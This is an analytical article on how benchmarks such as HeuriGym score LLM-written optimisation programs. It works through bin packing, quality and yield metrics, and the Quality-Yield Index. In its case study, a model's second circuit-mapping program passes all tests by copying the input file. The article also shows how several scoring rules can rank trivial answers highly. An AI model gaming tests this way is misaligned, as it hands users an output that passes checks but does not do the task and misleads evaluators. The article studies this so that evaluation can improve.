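# When passing tests and improving the objective come apart in LLM-written optimisation code

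## How language models write optimisation code and how it is tested

Large language models can write optimisation programs, which read a problem and search for the best answer they can find. When a model rewrites such a program after seeing its test results, the new version can pass every test within the time limit but return much worse answers than the old one could find. *HeuriGym* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. GPT-o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, first wrote a circuit-mapping program that found good solutions but often ran out of time. Its second version passed all the tests by copying the input circuit to the output.

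### Valid solutions and good solutions

Packing items into bins is a small example of an optimisation problem. Suppose every bin holds 10 units and six items have sizes 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The task is to put every item into a bin, without overfilling any bin, using as few bins as possible. The six sizes and the bin capacity together make up one instance of the problem. The number of bins is the objective, which in this case is minimised.

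A solution is valid (much of the literature says "feasible") if it satisfies all the constraints, whatever its objective value. Putting a 5 and the 6 in the same bin is invalid because their sizes add up to 11, which exceeds the capacity of 10. Giving each item its own bin is valid but uses six bins, twice as many as necessary. The sizes add up to 30, so at least three bins are needed, and three are enough: 7 with 3, 6 with 4, and 5 with 5.

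A program could group six items by trying all 203 possible groupings, but twenty items have about 52 trillion. Bin packing is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method for such problems that always finds the best solution and stays fast on every large instance. Programmers therefore often use heuristics, which usually find a good solution in reasonable time but do not guarantee the best one.

The "first fit" heuristic for bin packing takes the items in the order given and puts each into the first bin with room for it. On the list above, 3 and 4 share the first bin, the two 5s fill the second, and 6 and 7 each need a new one, which makes four bins. If the program first sorts the items from largest to smallest, the same rule finds the three-bin packing. Mathematicians have proved that plain first fit never needs more than 1.7 times the minimum number of bins, and that the sorted version never needs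 more than 11/9 of the minimum plus two-thirds of a bin. Other heuristics start from a finished packing and keep swapping items between bins to try to empty one, and they can run for as long as the user allows.

The time limit matters because evaluators normally count a run that reaches it as a failure. If a program writes out its answer only at the end, a run that needed one more second scores the same as a crash, however good the packing it had found. Whoever writes the program therefore has to decide how much searching will fit. The choice of programming language can determine whether a program produces an answer in time. When Chen and colleagues had Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro write a circuit-mapping program in Python, its first attempt produced no valid solution for any circuit. A single attempt in C++, which runs much faster, produced one for 77% of them.

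### The refinement loop in HeuriGym

Chen and colleagues, from Cornell, Harvard and NVIDIA, presented the HeuriGym benchmark at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. It has nine problems with 218 instances in total. The researchers left out famous problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because a model may have memorised the textbook algorithms for them. They kept a problem only if the most-cited paper on it had fewer than 1,000 citations.

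| Problem | What the program has to do | Instances | Time limit (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator scheduling | Assign the operations of a hardware design to clock cycles so that the last one finishes early | 24 | 10 |
| Technology mapping | Cover a logic circuit with as few lookup tables as possible | 31 | 10 |
| Global routing | Plan the paths of wires across a chip | 24 | 300 |
| E-graph extraction | Pick the cheapest of many equivalent forms of a program | 23 | 10 |
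| Intra-operator parallelism | Spread a machine-learning model over several chips at low cost, within a memory limit | 28 | 60 |
| Protein sequence design | Choose a sequence that suits a target protein structure | 24 | 10 |
| Mendelian error detection | Find the fewest corrections that make a family's genetic records consistent | 20 | 10 |
| Airline crew pairing | Cover all flights with crew trips at low cost | 14 | 10 |
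| Pickup and delivery with time windows | Route vehicles cheaply while keeping to delivery times | 30 | 60 |

These instances have too many candidates to try them all. Chen and colleagues put the size of the search space for intra-operator parallelism at 10 to the power of 65,000.

The model receives a prompt that describes the machine (eight processor cores), the time limit and the Python libraries that the program may use. The prompt also gives some background on the problem, a mathematical statement of the objective and constraints, and the format of the input and output files. The only code provided is a function header with one input file and one output file. The model writes the rest, including the code that reads the instance, the data structures, the search and the code that writes out the solution. The resulting programs are typically more than 300 lines long.

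According to *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026), most existing methods have the model rewrite only the part of a program that improves a solution, and keep fixed the part that builds the initial solution. A bad rewrite then damages only one component. In HeuriGym, by contrast, the model may replace the entire algorithm, including the search, between attempts.

Once the model has written a program, the framework runs it, and each run has to get through three stages:

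1. The program must execute, which means that it loads its libraries and can read and write files.
2. It must write a non-empty output in the right format before the timeout.
3. The output must satisfy the verifier, a program that checks every constraint of the problem. For bin packing, a verifier would check that each item sits in exactly one bin and that no bin holds more than 10 units.

The programs DeepSeek-V3 wrote on its first attempt at each of the nine problems ran on 90.8% of the instances, produced usable output in time for 66.1%, and gave a valid solution for only 14.2%. A separate evaluator program computes the objective value of each valid solution.

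The framework then adds the solution, the execution trace, the verifier's messages and the cost to the prompt for the next attempt. It also includes the instances concerned and a few lines of guidance, which are worded differently if any test failed. This cycle is called the refinement loop. Because the feedback includes costs, the model receives more information than a list of passes and failures.

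The feedback in the prompt comes only from about five small demonstration instances per problem. The researchers hold back the other instances, which are at least ten times larger, until the model's performance has settled. An algorithm whose running time grows steeply with input size can therefore do well on the demonstration instances but time out on the larger ones used for the final evaluation.

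The original experiments gave nine models, all from late 2024 to mid-2025, ten attempts per problem. The loop helps models produce valid solutions. GPT-o4-mini-high had valid solutions for 53.2% of all instances after one attempt and 74.8% after ten. Chen and colleagues now list 21 models on the project's website, and the twelve newer ones had five attempts each.

### Yield and quality

Two numbers describe how well a program did. Yield is the share of instances for which the program returns a valid solution in time. If there are $N$ instances and the program returns valid solutions for $\hat{N}$ of them, then

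$$\text{Yield} = \frac{\hat{N}}{N}.$$

The first circuit-mapping program by GPT-o4-mini-high solved 14 of 31 circuits validly, so its yield was 14/31, or about 0.45.

Quality compares the cost of those valid solutions with a reference. Write $c$ for the program's cost on an instance and $r$ for the cost that an expert's program achieves on the same instance. The program's score on that instance is

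$$q = \min(1,\ r/c),$$

and quality is the average of these scores over the $\hat{N}$ instances with valid solutions:

$$\text{Quality} = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_{\hat{N}}}{\hat{N}}.$$

If the three-bin packing above is the reference, a program that uses four bins on that instance and matches the reference on a second one has a quality of (3/4 + 1)/2 = 0.875. A program that put each of the six items in its own bin would score 3/6 = 0.5 on the first instance alone.

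The reference solution comes from an expert program and may not be optimal, so a quality of 1 means "as good as the expert". Because quality is capped at 1, a program cannot make up for a poor result on one instance by beating the expert on another. Chen and colleagues also report an uncapped version, which is slightly higher for most models. A separate paper, *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization*, applies the two measures to four of the HeuriGym problems.

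A higher yield can come with lower quality, as the C++ experiment on circuit mapping shows. After ten Python attempts, Gemini-2.5-Pro reached a yield of 0.74 and a quality of 0.64. The single C++ attempt had a slightly higher yield, 0.77, but a quality of only 0.35, which corresponds to an objective value almost three times the reference, where lower is better.

Quality is averaged over valid solutions only, so programs with different yields are scored on different sets of instances. A slow, thorough program may finish only the small instances and score highly on them, while a faster program's average also includes the large ones. This may have affected one of the benchmark's own results. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, going from the lowest temperature to the highest reduced yield from 0.66 to 0.48 and raised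 quality from 0.53 to 0.77. They attribute the gain to greater creativity, which is plausible, but some of it could also come from hard instances dropping out of the average. It is safer to compare two programs only on the instances that both solved.

### What a test suite with a timeout measures

Benchmarks for model-written code usually report a pass rate. This is reasonable for most programming tasks, since a sorting program, for example, either sorts the list or doesn't. But an optimisation problem has many valid solutions of very different quality, and a test that checks only validity passes them all. The test harness runs the program on an instance, stops it at the timeout and records whether the verifier accepted the output. The share of runs that pass, called the yield, does not depend on the objective values of the solutions.

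Adding more tests of the same kind does not help. A program that gives each item its own bin will pass on any number of instances, as long as every item fits in a bin. To distinguish it from a program that packs well, the tests must compare how many bins each program uses.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own pass rate, which counts the instances that get through a given stage within a set number of attempts. They write that it "does not account for solution quality", so they added the separate quality measure. The pass rate is also cumulative. Once any attempt solves an instance, that instance stays counted as solved, so the rate can never fall from one attempt to the next, even if the latest program is worse than the one before it.

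A pass rate is more informative for some problems than for others. In global routing, none of the nine original models produced a valid solution in ten attempts, and in pickup and delivery five of the nine produced none. A high yield on either problem would be an achievement. In circuit mapping, the input is already close to a valid answer, so a program can reach full yield without any search. Measured by yield, the copying program was a large improvement on its predecessor, which had solved 14 of the 31 circuits.

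## Five attempts by one model at a circuit-mapping problem

The circuit-mapping problem in *HeuriGym* is technology mapping, a standard step in preparing a design for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a chip whose logic the user sets after manufacture. *HeuriGym* includes five successive programs that GPT-o4-mini-high wrote for the problem, so readers can compare each version with the one before.

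### Covering a circuit with lookup tables

A digital circuit is a network of gates. Each gate reads a few signals, which are 0 or 1, and computes a new one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. Most of the logic in an FPGA consists of lookup tables, small memories that store one output bit for each combination of inputs. A table with six inputs stores 64 bits and can compute any function of six signals, however many gates the original design used.

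Technology mapping replaces the gates with tables. A mapping is valid if every table has at most six inputs and the new circuit computes the same outputs as the old one. The objective is to use as few tables as possible, because a chip has a limited supply of them. HeuriGym's 31 circuits come from two public collections, EPFL and ISCAS85.

Suppose a circuit computes the AND of six inputs, $x_1$ to $x_6$, using five two-input gates in a chain. Gate $g_1$ combines $x_1$ and $x_2$, $g_2$ combines $g_1$ and $x_3$, and so on up to $g_5$, which combines $g_4$ and $x_6$. Using one table per gate takes five tables, but one is enough for the whole circuit because its output depends on only six signals.

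### Cuts and their costs

A mapping program decides which gates to merge into one table by looking at cuts. A cut of a gate is a set of signals, called leaves, such that every path from the circuit's inputs to the gate passes through at least one leaf. The leaves therefore determine the gate's output. If a cut has at most six leaves, a single table can replace the gate and everything between it and the leaves.

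In the AND example, the last gate has five cuts besides the gate itself:

- $\{g_4, x_6\}$
- $\{g_3, x_5, x_6\}$
- $\{g_2, x_4, x_5, x_6\}$
- $\{g_1, x_3, x_4, x_5, x_6\}$
- $\{x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, x_5, x_6\}$

*Mapping Fusion* (2025), a paper on FPGA design, divides mapping into three steps: enumerating cuts, selecting an efficient set of them that covers the whole circuit, and optionally improving the result.

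Cut enumeration starts at the circuit's inputs and works towards its outputs. For a gate with two inputs, the program forms the union of each cut of the first input with each cut of the second, and keeps the unions that have at most six leaves. It then adds the gate itself as a one-leaf cut, so later gates can use its output as a leaf.

The selection step commonly uses dynamic programming, a technique that solves small subproblems first and reuses their answers. The cost of a circuit input is 0. The cost of a gate $n$ is one table plus the costs of the leaves of its best cut:

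$$\text{cost}(n) = 1 + \min_{C} \sum_{m \in C} \text{cost}(m),$$

where $C$ ranges over the cuts of $n$ with at most six leaves, leaving out the cut that consists of $n$ itself. In the AND example, gates $g_1$ to $g_4$ each cost 1, because a single table can compute any of them directly from the circuit's inputs. For $g_5$, the cut $\{g_4, x_6\}$ gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, while the cut made up of the six inputs gives 1. The program picks the second. It then works back from the circuit's outputs, writes a table for each output gate, and does the same for any leaf that is itself a gate.

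The recurrence gives the exact minimum if every signal feeds only one gate. If a gate feeds two others whose signals later meet again, the sum can count its table twice, so the recurrence may favour the wrong cut. The expert program in HeuriGym is ABC, a widely used tool for circuit design. According to *MEC* (2023), a paper about checking mapped circuits against their originals, ABC first merges several optimised versions of the circuit, then enumerates cuts and chooses one per node to keep signal paths short. It then revisits those choices to use fewer tables, a step that none of the model's five programs contains.

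### Attempt 1: a search without a limit

The table summarises the five programs. The results are those that Chen and colleagues describe.

| Attempt | Method | Cuts kept per gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut enumeration and dynamic programming | No limit | High quality, but low yield because of timeouts |
| 2 | Copy of the input | None computed | Passes all test cases, poor quality |
| 3 | Search with a limit on cuts | 20 | Better quality than attempt 2, yield below 100% |
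| 4 | Search with a higher limit and stored costs | 30 | Wider search, possibly better quality |
| 5 | Search with a limit that depends on circuit size | 64 for small circuits, fewer for large ones | Best combination of yield and quality |

Attempt 1 is a program of almost 290 lines that follows the standard method. It reads the circuit, removes gates that no output depends on, enumerates the cuts, applies the recurrence and writes out the tables. Its weakness is keeping every useful cut of up to six leaves.

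The number of cuts depends on the shape of the circuit. In a tree of two-input gates, where each signal feeds only one gate, no gate has more than 65 cuts of up to six leaves. But in most real circuits, signals branch and meet again. Cuts of neighbouring gates then share leaves, so more of their unions stay within the limit of six, and the lists of cuts can keep growing from gate to gate. Chen and colleagues call this an exponential explosion. The six-leaf limit actually makes the growth polynomial, but the bound rises with the sixth power of the circuit's size, and the program had only ten seconds per circuit.

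The code does have a pruning function, `prune_cuts`, but it discards a cut only if another cut is a subset of it. This never worsens the result, because the smaller cut's cost is no higher. However, the function doesn't limit the length of a list, and checking a list of 1,000 cuts at one gate can take up to a million comparisons. The program also opens its output file only after it has chosen the whole mapping, so a timeout during enumeration leaves nothing to score.

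GPT-o4-mini-high's benchmark results on this problem fit this description. It solved 14 circuits on its first attempt, and only two others had usable output in time. These numbers may come from a different run, since *HeuriGym* does not link them to the programs in the case study. The model could only run at a temperature of 1, so two runs could produce quite different programs.

### Attempt 2: a copy of the input

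Attempt 2 is about 30 lines long. It reads the input file, drops comments and blank lines, rejoins split lines, and writes the result to the output file. It has no code for gates, cuts or tables.

The copy is a valid mapping because the input and output files use the same format. The input file names the circuit's inputs and outputs, then describes each gate by its input signals and the rows of its truth table. Lookup tables are described the same way, so the copied file is also a solution with one table per gate. It computes the right outputs because it is the original circuit, and a two-input gate is within the six-input limit.

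The program does not check that limit. A gate with seven inputs would make the copy invalid, so if the program passed every test, the tested circuits had no gates that large.

For the six-input AND, the copy uses five tables where one is enough. If the expert program finds the one-table solution, the copy's quality on that circuit is

$$q = \min(1,\ 1/5) = 0.2.$$

The score can be lower on other circuits. Where signals branch and meet again, a six-input table can replace more than five gates.

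Any mapping built from cuts has at most one table per gate, so the method of attempt 1 could not have produced a mapping with more tables than the copy. The copy may even have slightly more tables than that method's worst possible result, because it keeps the gates that no output depends on.

Chen and colleagues write that attempt 2 "passes all test cases within the timeout", but it is not clear which test cases they mean. In their refinement prompts, the term refers to the small demonstration instances. In the main text it refers to the benchmark results, and on the *HeuriGym* website it covers all 218 instances. The wider meaning seems more likely, since they attribute the low yield of attempt 1 to larger datasets in the same passage. The difference matters little for the copying program, because its running time grows in proportion to the length of the file and large circuits should not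 make it time out.

The model's results table shows valid solutions for all 31 circuits within five attempts. This count is cumulative, so a single copying program could account for all 31. If the table and the case study describe the same run, the result may be due more to attempt 2 than to any of the programs that search.

### Attempts 3 to 5: a search with a limit

Attempt 3 brings back cut enumeration and dynamic programming, but keeps at most 20 cuts per gate. If each input of a two-input gate has at most $M$ cuts, the gate has at most $M \times M$ unions, so a limit of 20 allows 400 unions per gate and a limit of 30 allows 900. The total work for enumeration then grows roughly in proportion to the number of gates, instead of depending on how often signals branch and meet again.

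Attempt 3 also stores each cut as one long binary number, with a digit for every node in the circuit (a node is a gate or a circuit input), whereas attempt 1 stored it as a set of names. The change lets the program form a union of cuts in a single fast operation. Chen and colleagues credit attempt 3 with faster bitwise computation of the truth tables, but attempt 1 already computed them that way.

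When the number of cuts is limited, their order matters because the program discards whatever comes last. Attempt 3 ranks cuts by their number of leaves, smallest first, so it discards large cuts first, although they often absorb the most gates. On the six-input AND, a limit of three cuts per gate would make Attempt 3 discard the cuts that reach back to the circuit's inputs and end up with three tables. With its real limit of 20, it finds the one-table solution, since no gate in the example has more than six cuts.

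Attempt 4 raises the limit to 30. It also calculates the cost of a cut once, when it forms the cut, and stores the result. In the listing, the program also ranks cuts by cost instead of by number of leaves, which may matter more than the ten extra cuts. With this ranking, the program finds the one-table solution to the AND example even with a limit of three.

Attempt 4 also introduces a weakness because it no longer adds each gate to its own list of cuts. For a later gate with two inputs, it can treat both inputs as leaves or trace back through both, but it cannot treat one as a leaf and trace back through the other. This rules out some good mappings, and attempt 5 has the same weakness.

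Attempt 5 sets the limit according to the number of nodes:

| Nodes in the circuit | Cuts kept per gate | Unions per two-input gate, at most | Unions for the largest such circuit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 | 64 | 4,096 | 6.1 million |
| 1,501 to 3,000 | 48 | 2,304 | 6.9 million |
| 3,001 to 5,000 | 32 | 1,024 | 5.1 million |

The limit is lower still for larger circuits. The last column, which treats every node as a two-input gate, shows that the maximum work is similar at the top of each size range. The scheme therefore gives small circuits a more thorough search within the same ten seconds. With a fixed limit of 30, a circuit of 1,500 nodes would need at most 1.35 million unions and would probably leave much of the time unused.

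To save time, attempt 5 adds the stored costs of two cuts to get the cost of their union. If the cuts share a leaf that is a gate, the sum includes that leaf's cost twice, so the estimate is less accurate than in attempt 4. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that attempt 5 had the best combined score for yield and quality. They also report that a substantial gap to expert tools remained.

They do not explain why attempt 3 still failed on some circuits, but the code suggests one possible reason. For every table it writes, the program goes through the whole list of nodes twice, once to find the leaves of the cut and once to find the gates inside it. A circuit with 10,000 nodes and 3,000 tables would need 60 million steps, however few cuts the program had kept. Attempt 4 adds a third pass that can never select anything, because its condition is always false. Attempt 5 needs only one pass per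 table. Some of the lost time was therefore spent outside the search, and removing it did not reduce quality.

### Overcorrection

Chen and colleagues write that the model "overcorrects" in attempt 2. An overcorrection is a change between attempts that fixes a reported failure but gives up more solution quality than necessary. Here, the model stopped the timeouts by removing the entire search.

Many repairs for a timeout reduce quality somewhat, so a loss of quality alone does not make a change an overcorrection. The limit of 20 cuts in attempt 3 can also lead to worse mappings than an unlimited search, but this is a normal trade-off because the limit keeps most of the method and makes it much faster.

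Attempt 2 could have kept the good mappings from attempt 1 and still returned something for the circuits that had timed out. The program could have run the original search for, say, eight seconds and copied the input only if the search had not finished. If the search matched the expert on half of the circuits and timed out on the rest, and the copy scored 0.2 on every circuit, the combined program would have full yield and a quality of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the copy alone.

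The term describes only the change in the code, not the model's intent. The published programs contain no evidence about whether the model meant to avoid the search or mislead anyone.

This case shows that overcorrection can happen, but not how common it is. It is a single sequence of programs by one model, in a paper first posted in June 2025. Chen and colleagues chose it to illustrate both the promise and the limits of such models, and they do not report how many other runs overcorrected. The model had returned to a real search by attempt 3, but if the loop had stopped at the first program to pass every test, the user would have received the copying program.

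## Trivial valid answers and the scores they receive

The copying program passed its tests because the input of the circuit-mapping problem is already a valid solution. Many other optimisation problems have a trivial solution that a programmer can write down with almost no search. The quality of this solution ranges from optimal to worthless depending on the problem, and some scoring rules rank it above the output of a much better algorithm.

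### Trivial answers by problem type

The table lists trivial solutions for five well-known problems. Quality is the best possible objective value divided by the trivial solution's value. For the knapsack problem, where a higher value is better, it is the trivial solution's value divided by the best possible value.

| Problem | Trivial valid solution | Cost compared with the best solution | Example | Quality in the example |
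|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | One bin per item | Number of items divided by the fewest bins possible | 100 items that exactly fill 25 bins: 4 times | 0.25 |
| Graph colouring (linked vertices need different colours) | One colour per vertex | Number of vertices divided by the fewest colours possible | A map of 1,000 regions, for which four colours are enough: at least 250 times | 0.004 or less |
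| Scheduling jobs on several machines | One job after another | At most the number of machines | Ten machines that could all be busy the whole time: 10 times | 0.1 |
| Vehicle routing | One vehicle per customer | At most the number of customers on the longest list in the best plan | 20 neighbouring customers far from the depot, all on one route: almost 20 times | Just over 0.05 |
| Knapsack (pack the most valuable items within a weight limit) | An empty knapsack | No finite ratio, because the value is zero | Any | 0 |

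In a schedule of $L$ hours, $m$ machines can do at most $m \times L$ hours of work, so doing the same work one job at a time takes at most $m$ times as long. In vehicle routing, a route has to reach its farthest customer and come back, which is at least as long as the average round trip to the customers on that route. Replacing a route of $k$ customers with $k$ separate trips therefore makes the total distance at most $k$ times as long.

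The prompt for operator scheduling in *HeuriGym* includes a small example in which two multiplications take three cycles each and can run at the same time, and a one-cycle subtraction needs both results. The best schedule takes four cycles. Running the operations one after another takes seven, which gives a quality of 4/7, or 0.57.

Trivial solutions to routing problems are usually much worse. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares solvers on random maps of 1,000 cities, and the shortest average tour it lists has a length of 23.3. The cities lie in a square with sides of 1, where two random points are on average about 0.52 apart. Visiting the cities in the order of the input file would therefore produce a tour of about 521, which is about 22 times as long.

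The quality of a trivial solution also depends on the instance. If every item is larger than half a bin, no two fit together, so one bin per item is the best possible packing. In general, the quality score for one bin per item is at least the average item size, measured as a fraction of a bin. A program can therefore score highly without searching for a good packing.

### Problems where a valid solution is hard to find

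Other problems have no obvious trivial solution. In global routing, for example, thousands of wires must share limited space on a chip, and none of the nine original models in *HeuriGym* found a valid plan. Every model except LLaMA-4-Maverick wrote programs that ran. GPT-o4-mini-high's first program wrote usable output for all 24 instances, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet did so within five attempts, but the verifier rejected every plan.

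Pickup and delivery with time windows gave a similar result. Eight of the nine models produced usable output for all 30 instances within ten attempts, but only Gemini-2.5-Flash found valid solutions to most of them (29). The next best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, solved nine, and GPT-o4-mini-high solved one. Using one vehicle per order is valid for some problems of this kind, but a limit on fleet size can rule it out.

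A small change in the constraints can remove a trivial solution. *CO-Bench* has 36 problems, and two pairs of them illustrate this:

- In set covering, a program chooses sets that together contain every element, and choosing all the sets is valid. In set partitioning, each element must appear in exactly one chosen set, and merely deciding whether a valid choice exists is NP-complete.
- An empty knapsack is valid in the multidimensional knapsack problem. The multi-demand version adds minimum requirements, which an empty knapsack fails to meet.

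A high yield is an achievement on the second problem of each pair, but not on the first.

A model may not submit a trivial solution even where one exists. Five of the nine original models produced no valid circuit mapping in ten attempts each, although each had usable output for at least 29 of the 31 circuits. A working copy of the input would have solved at least the circuits without very wide gates, so none of these 50 attempts can have been a working copy. This suggests that models did not routinely fall back on copying.

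### SOLVE counts an instance once any attempt has solved it

The pass rate in *HeuriGym* is called SOLVE. For a stage $s$ and a number of attempts $i$, it is the share of instances that passed the stage at least once in the first $i$ attempts:

$$\text{SOLVE}_s@i = \frac{\text{instances that passed stage } s \text{ in any of attempts } 1 \text{ to } i}{N}.$$

A program passes stage I if it executes, stage II if it produces usable output in time, and stage III if its solution is valid. At stage III with $i = 1$, SOLVE equals the yield of the first program. With more attempts, SOLVE counts instances solved by any program in the series, so no single program needs to have solved them all.

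A single copying program could therefore explain GPT-o4-mini-high's rise on circuit mapping from 45.2% after one attempt to 100% after five. This is an inference, and several programs that each solved some of the circuits could also have produced that result.

Chen and colleagues calculate yield differently, taking it for each problem from the attempt with the highest combined score for yield and quality. The difference between the two measures is therefore the number of instances a model solved in some attempt but not with its highest-scoring program. For GPT-o4-mini-high, SOLVE after ten attempts covers 163 of the 218 instances and yield covers 151. This difference of 12 is the largest of any model, and the other eight models have differences between 0 and 8. A copying program that solved every circuit but scored lower than a search with a lower yield would create such a difference. The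 published results do not show which problems the 12 instances belong to.

### The Quality-Yield Index

The combined score in *HeuriGym* is the Quality-Yield Index (QYI), the harmonic mean of quality $Q$ and yield $Y$:

$$\text{QYI} = \frac{2QY}{Q + Y}.$$

The harmonic mean of two numbers is never higher than their ordinary average and falls further below it as the numbers move apart. In the C++ experiment on circuit mapping, the C++ program had a slightly higher yield than the Python program but much lower quality. The C++ program's QYI was 0.48 and the Python program's was 0.69, so the index correctly ranked the Python program as the better mapper.

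It does not always do so. Suppose a slow search solves 45% of the instances with a quality of 0.95. Its QYI is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.45}{0.95 + 0.45} = 0.61.$$

A trivial program with a yield of 1 and a quality of 0.2 scores 0.33 and loses. If its quality is 0.5, however, it scores 0.67 and wins. In general, a program with full yield overtakes one with quality $Q$ and yield $Y$ when its own quality exceeds

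$$\frac{QY}{Q + Y - QY}.$$

For the slow search, this threshold is 0.44. Giving each vertex its own colour will almost never reach it on a large graph, but putting each item in its own bin reaches it whenever the items take up at least 44% of a bin on average. When there are two machines, running jobs one after another always has a quality of at least 0.5. This gives a QYI of at least 0.67, which is higher than the best overall score of the nine original models, 0.62 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

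The full definition of the index has a parameter $\beta$ that sets how much yield counts relative to quality:

$$\text{QYI} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,QY}{\beta^2 Q + Y}.$$

Chen and colleagues use $\beta = 1$, which gives the simple harmonic mean. Other values can reverse the ranking:

| Program | Yield | Quality | QYI, $\beta = 0.5$ | QYI, $\beta = 1$ | QYI, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow search | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
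| Trivial program on a problem where it does badly | 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Trivial program on a problem where it does fairly well | 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the slow search beats both trivial programs. With $\beta = 2$, it loses to both.

Whether a trivial program should rank first depends on how bad it is to have no answer. A delivery company without a plan cannot deliver anything that day, so it may prefer mediocre routes every day to excellent routes on 45% of days. In circuit mapping, though, the trivial solution is the file the user started with, so returning it gives the user nothing new.

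A reader also cannot tell from a rise in the index whether yield or quality improved. *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* reports gains of up to 0.17 in QYI on instances not used to develop the programs. A program whose quality stays at 0.6 would gain that much if its yield rose from 0.56 to 1.

### Why average quality can rise when fewer instances are solved

Quality has a different weakness, because it covers only the instances with valid solutions. Suppose a program solves six easy instances with a score of 0.9 each and four hard ones with 0.5 each. Its yield is 1 and its quality is 0.74. If a new version fails on the four hard instances, quality rises to 0.9 although no solution has improved. However, yield falls to 0.6, which lowers QYI from 0.85 to 0.72.

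Gemini-2.5-Flash's results in the temperature experiment in *HeuriGym* look like an example of this effect:

| Temperature | Instances solved (of 218) | Yield | Quality | QYI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 104 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

But the loss of hard instances probably explains only a small part of the rise. When the number of solved instances fell by 39, quality rose by 0.04. The large increase came between temperatures 0.5 and 1, where the number of solved instances barely changed.

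The way the benchmark combines its nine problems is a better explanation. Overall quality is an average over the problems, weighted by their number of instances, and a problem without any valid solution seems to count as 0. Chen and colleagues do not state this rule, but it can be inferred from their numbers. At temperature 0, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved nothing in circuit mapping, global routing or airline crew pairing. If the average had left out these three problems, the model's QYI could have been at most 0.47, but it was 0.57.

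With three problems at 0, even perfect solutions to the other six would have given an overall quality of only 0.68. If the same rule applied at temperature 1, the model must have solved at least one instance of a problem it had previously failed completely to reach 0.77. If a program solves just one small circuit as well as the expert program does, the quality for circuit mapping goes from 0 to 1, which adds 31/218, or 0.14, to overall quality but less than 0.005 to overall yield.

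The published temperature results are not split by problem, so this explanation is an inference. Still, the jump from 0.53 to 0.77 is weak evidence that the model found better solutions to the same instances.

Chen and colleagues describe a "fundamental trade-off between quality and yield" in these experiments. Of the eight models they ran at temperatures 0 and 1, four had lower yield and higher quality at 1. Gemini-2.5-Pro got worse on both measures, with yield falling from 0.65 to 0.52 and quality from 0.67 to 0.49. Qwen3-235B improved on both. They ran each setting only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

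### Reading the HeuriGym leaderboard

The public leaderboard of *HeuriGym* covers 21 models, and the project's repository dates *HeuriGym*'s latest results to February 2026. The overall quality column needs care, because the website does not average the quality scores. It calculates quality from the overall yield and the overall index:

$$Q = \frac{\text{QYI} \times Y}{2Y - \text{QYI}}.$$

The formula is exact for a single problem. For weighted averages over nine problems, it gives a lower bound that is often well below the true average. The table applies the formula to the four highest-scoring of the original nine models, using the paper's results.

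| Model | Yield | QYI | Average quality in the paper | Quality from the website's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

For Gemini-2.5-Flash at temperature 1, the formula gives 0.53 where the paper reports 0.77. Most of the apparent gain from a higher temperature disappears.

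The tables for individual problems are more useful for finding trivial programs. In these tables, a yield of 1 with a QYI below 0.67 means that the program's average quality is below 0.5. The cause could be a trivial program or a weak search, and the only way to tell is to read the code.

The newer models had only five attempts, so a fair comparison of SOLVE uses the original models' scores after five attempts. For GPT-o4-mini-high, that score is 69.7% of all instances instead of 74.8%.

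### How other benchmarks score poor solutions

*CO-Bench* combines validity and quality in one average. If a program's objective value is $h$ and the best known value is $h^*$, its score on an instance is

$$s = \frac{\min(|h|, |h^*|)}{\max(|h|, |h^*|)}.$$

Errors, timeouts and invalid solutions score 0. As long as no solution beats the best known value, the average score over all instances of a problem equals yield times quality, measured against that value. The slow search from the earlier example would score 0.43, and the two trivial programs 0.2 and 0.5. The ranking is the same as with the standard QYI, and the quality at which the trivial program overtakes the slow search is almost the same, 0.43 instead of 0.44.

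A valid but nearly worthless solution adds nothing to the average in CO-Bench, but it can raise the QYI of a program whose quality is higher than its yield. If the slow search returned such solutions for another 20% of the instances, its yield would rise to 0.65, its quality would fall to 0.66, and its QYI would rise from 0.61 to 0.65.

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the primal gap, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. For a valid solution, the gap is the difference between the solution's cost and the best known cost, divided by the larger of the two costs. In ordinary cases this equals 1 minus the CO-Bench score, so a trivial solution that scores 0.2 on CO-Bench has a gap of 0.8. An invalid solution has a gap of 1.

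Feng and colleagues state that every valid solution has a gap below 1, but their formula allows an exception. In the maximum independent set problem, a program looks for the largest set of vertices in which no two are linked. The empty set is the most trivial valid solution, and its objective value of 0 gives it a gap of exactly 1, the same score as a failure.

An average gap may not show whether solutions were poor or missing. Feng and colleagues report a gap of 77% on hard travelling salesman instances for LEHD, a neural network that builds tours directly. If every tour were valid and had this gap, each would be more than four times as long as the best known one. The same average could come from much better tours on some instances and failures on the rest. In their charts, an asterisk marks results that include failures.

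Read literally, the formulas in both benchmarks also lower a program's score for beating the best known solution. A solution with a cost 5% below the best known would score 0.95 in CO-Bench, but 1 under HeuriGym's cap.

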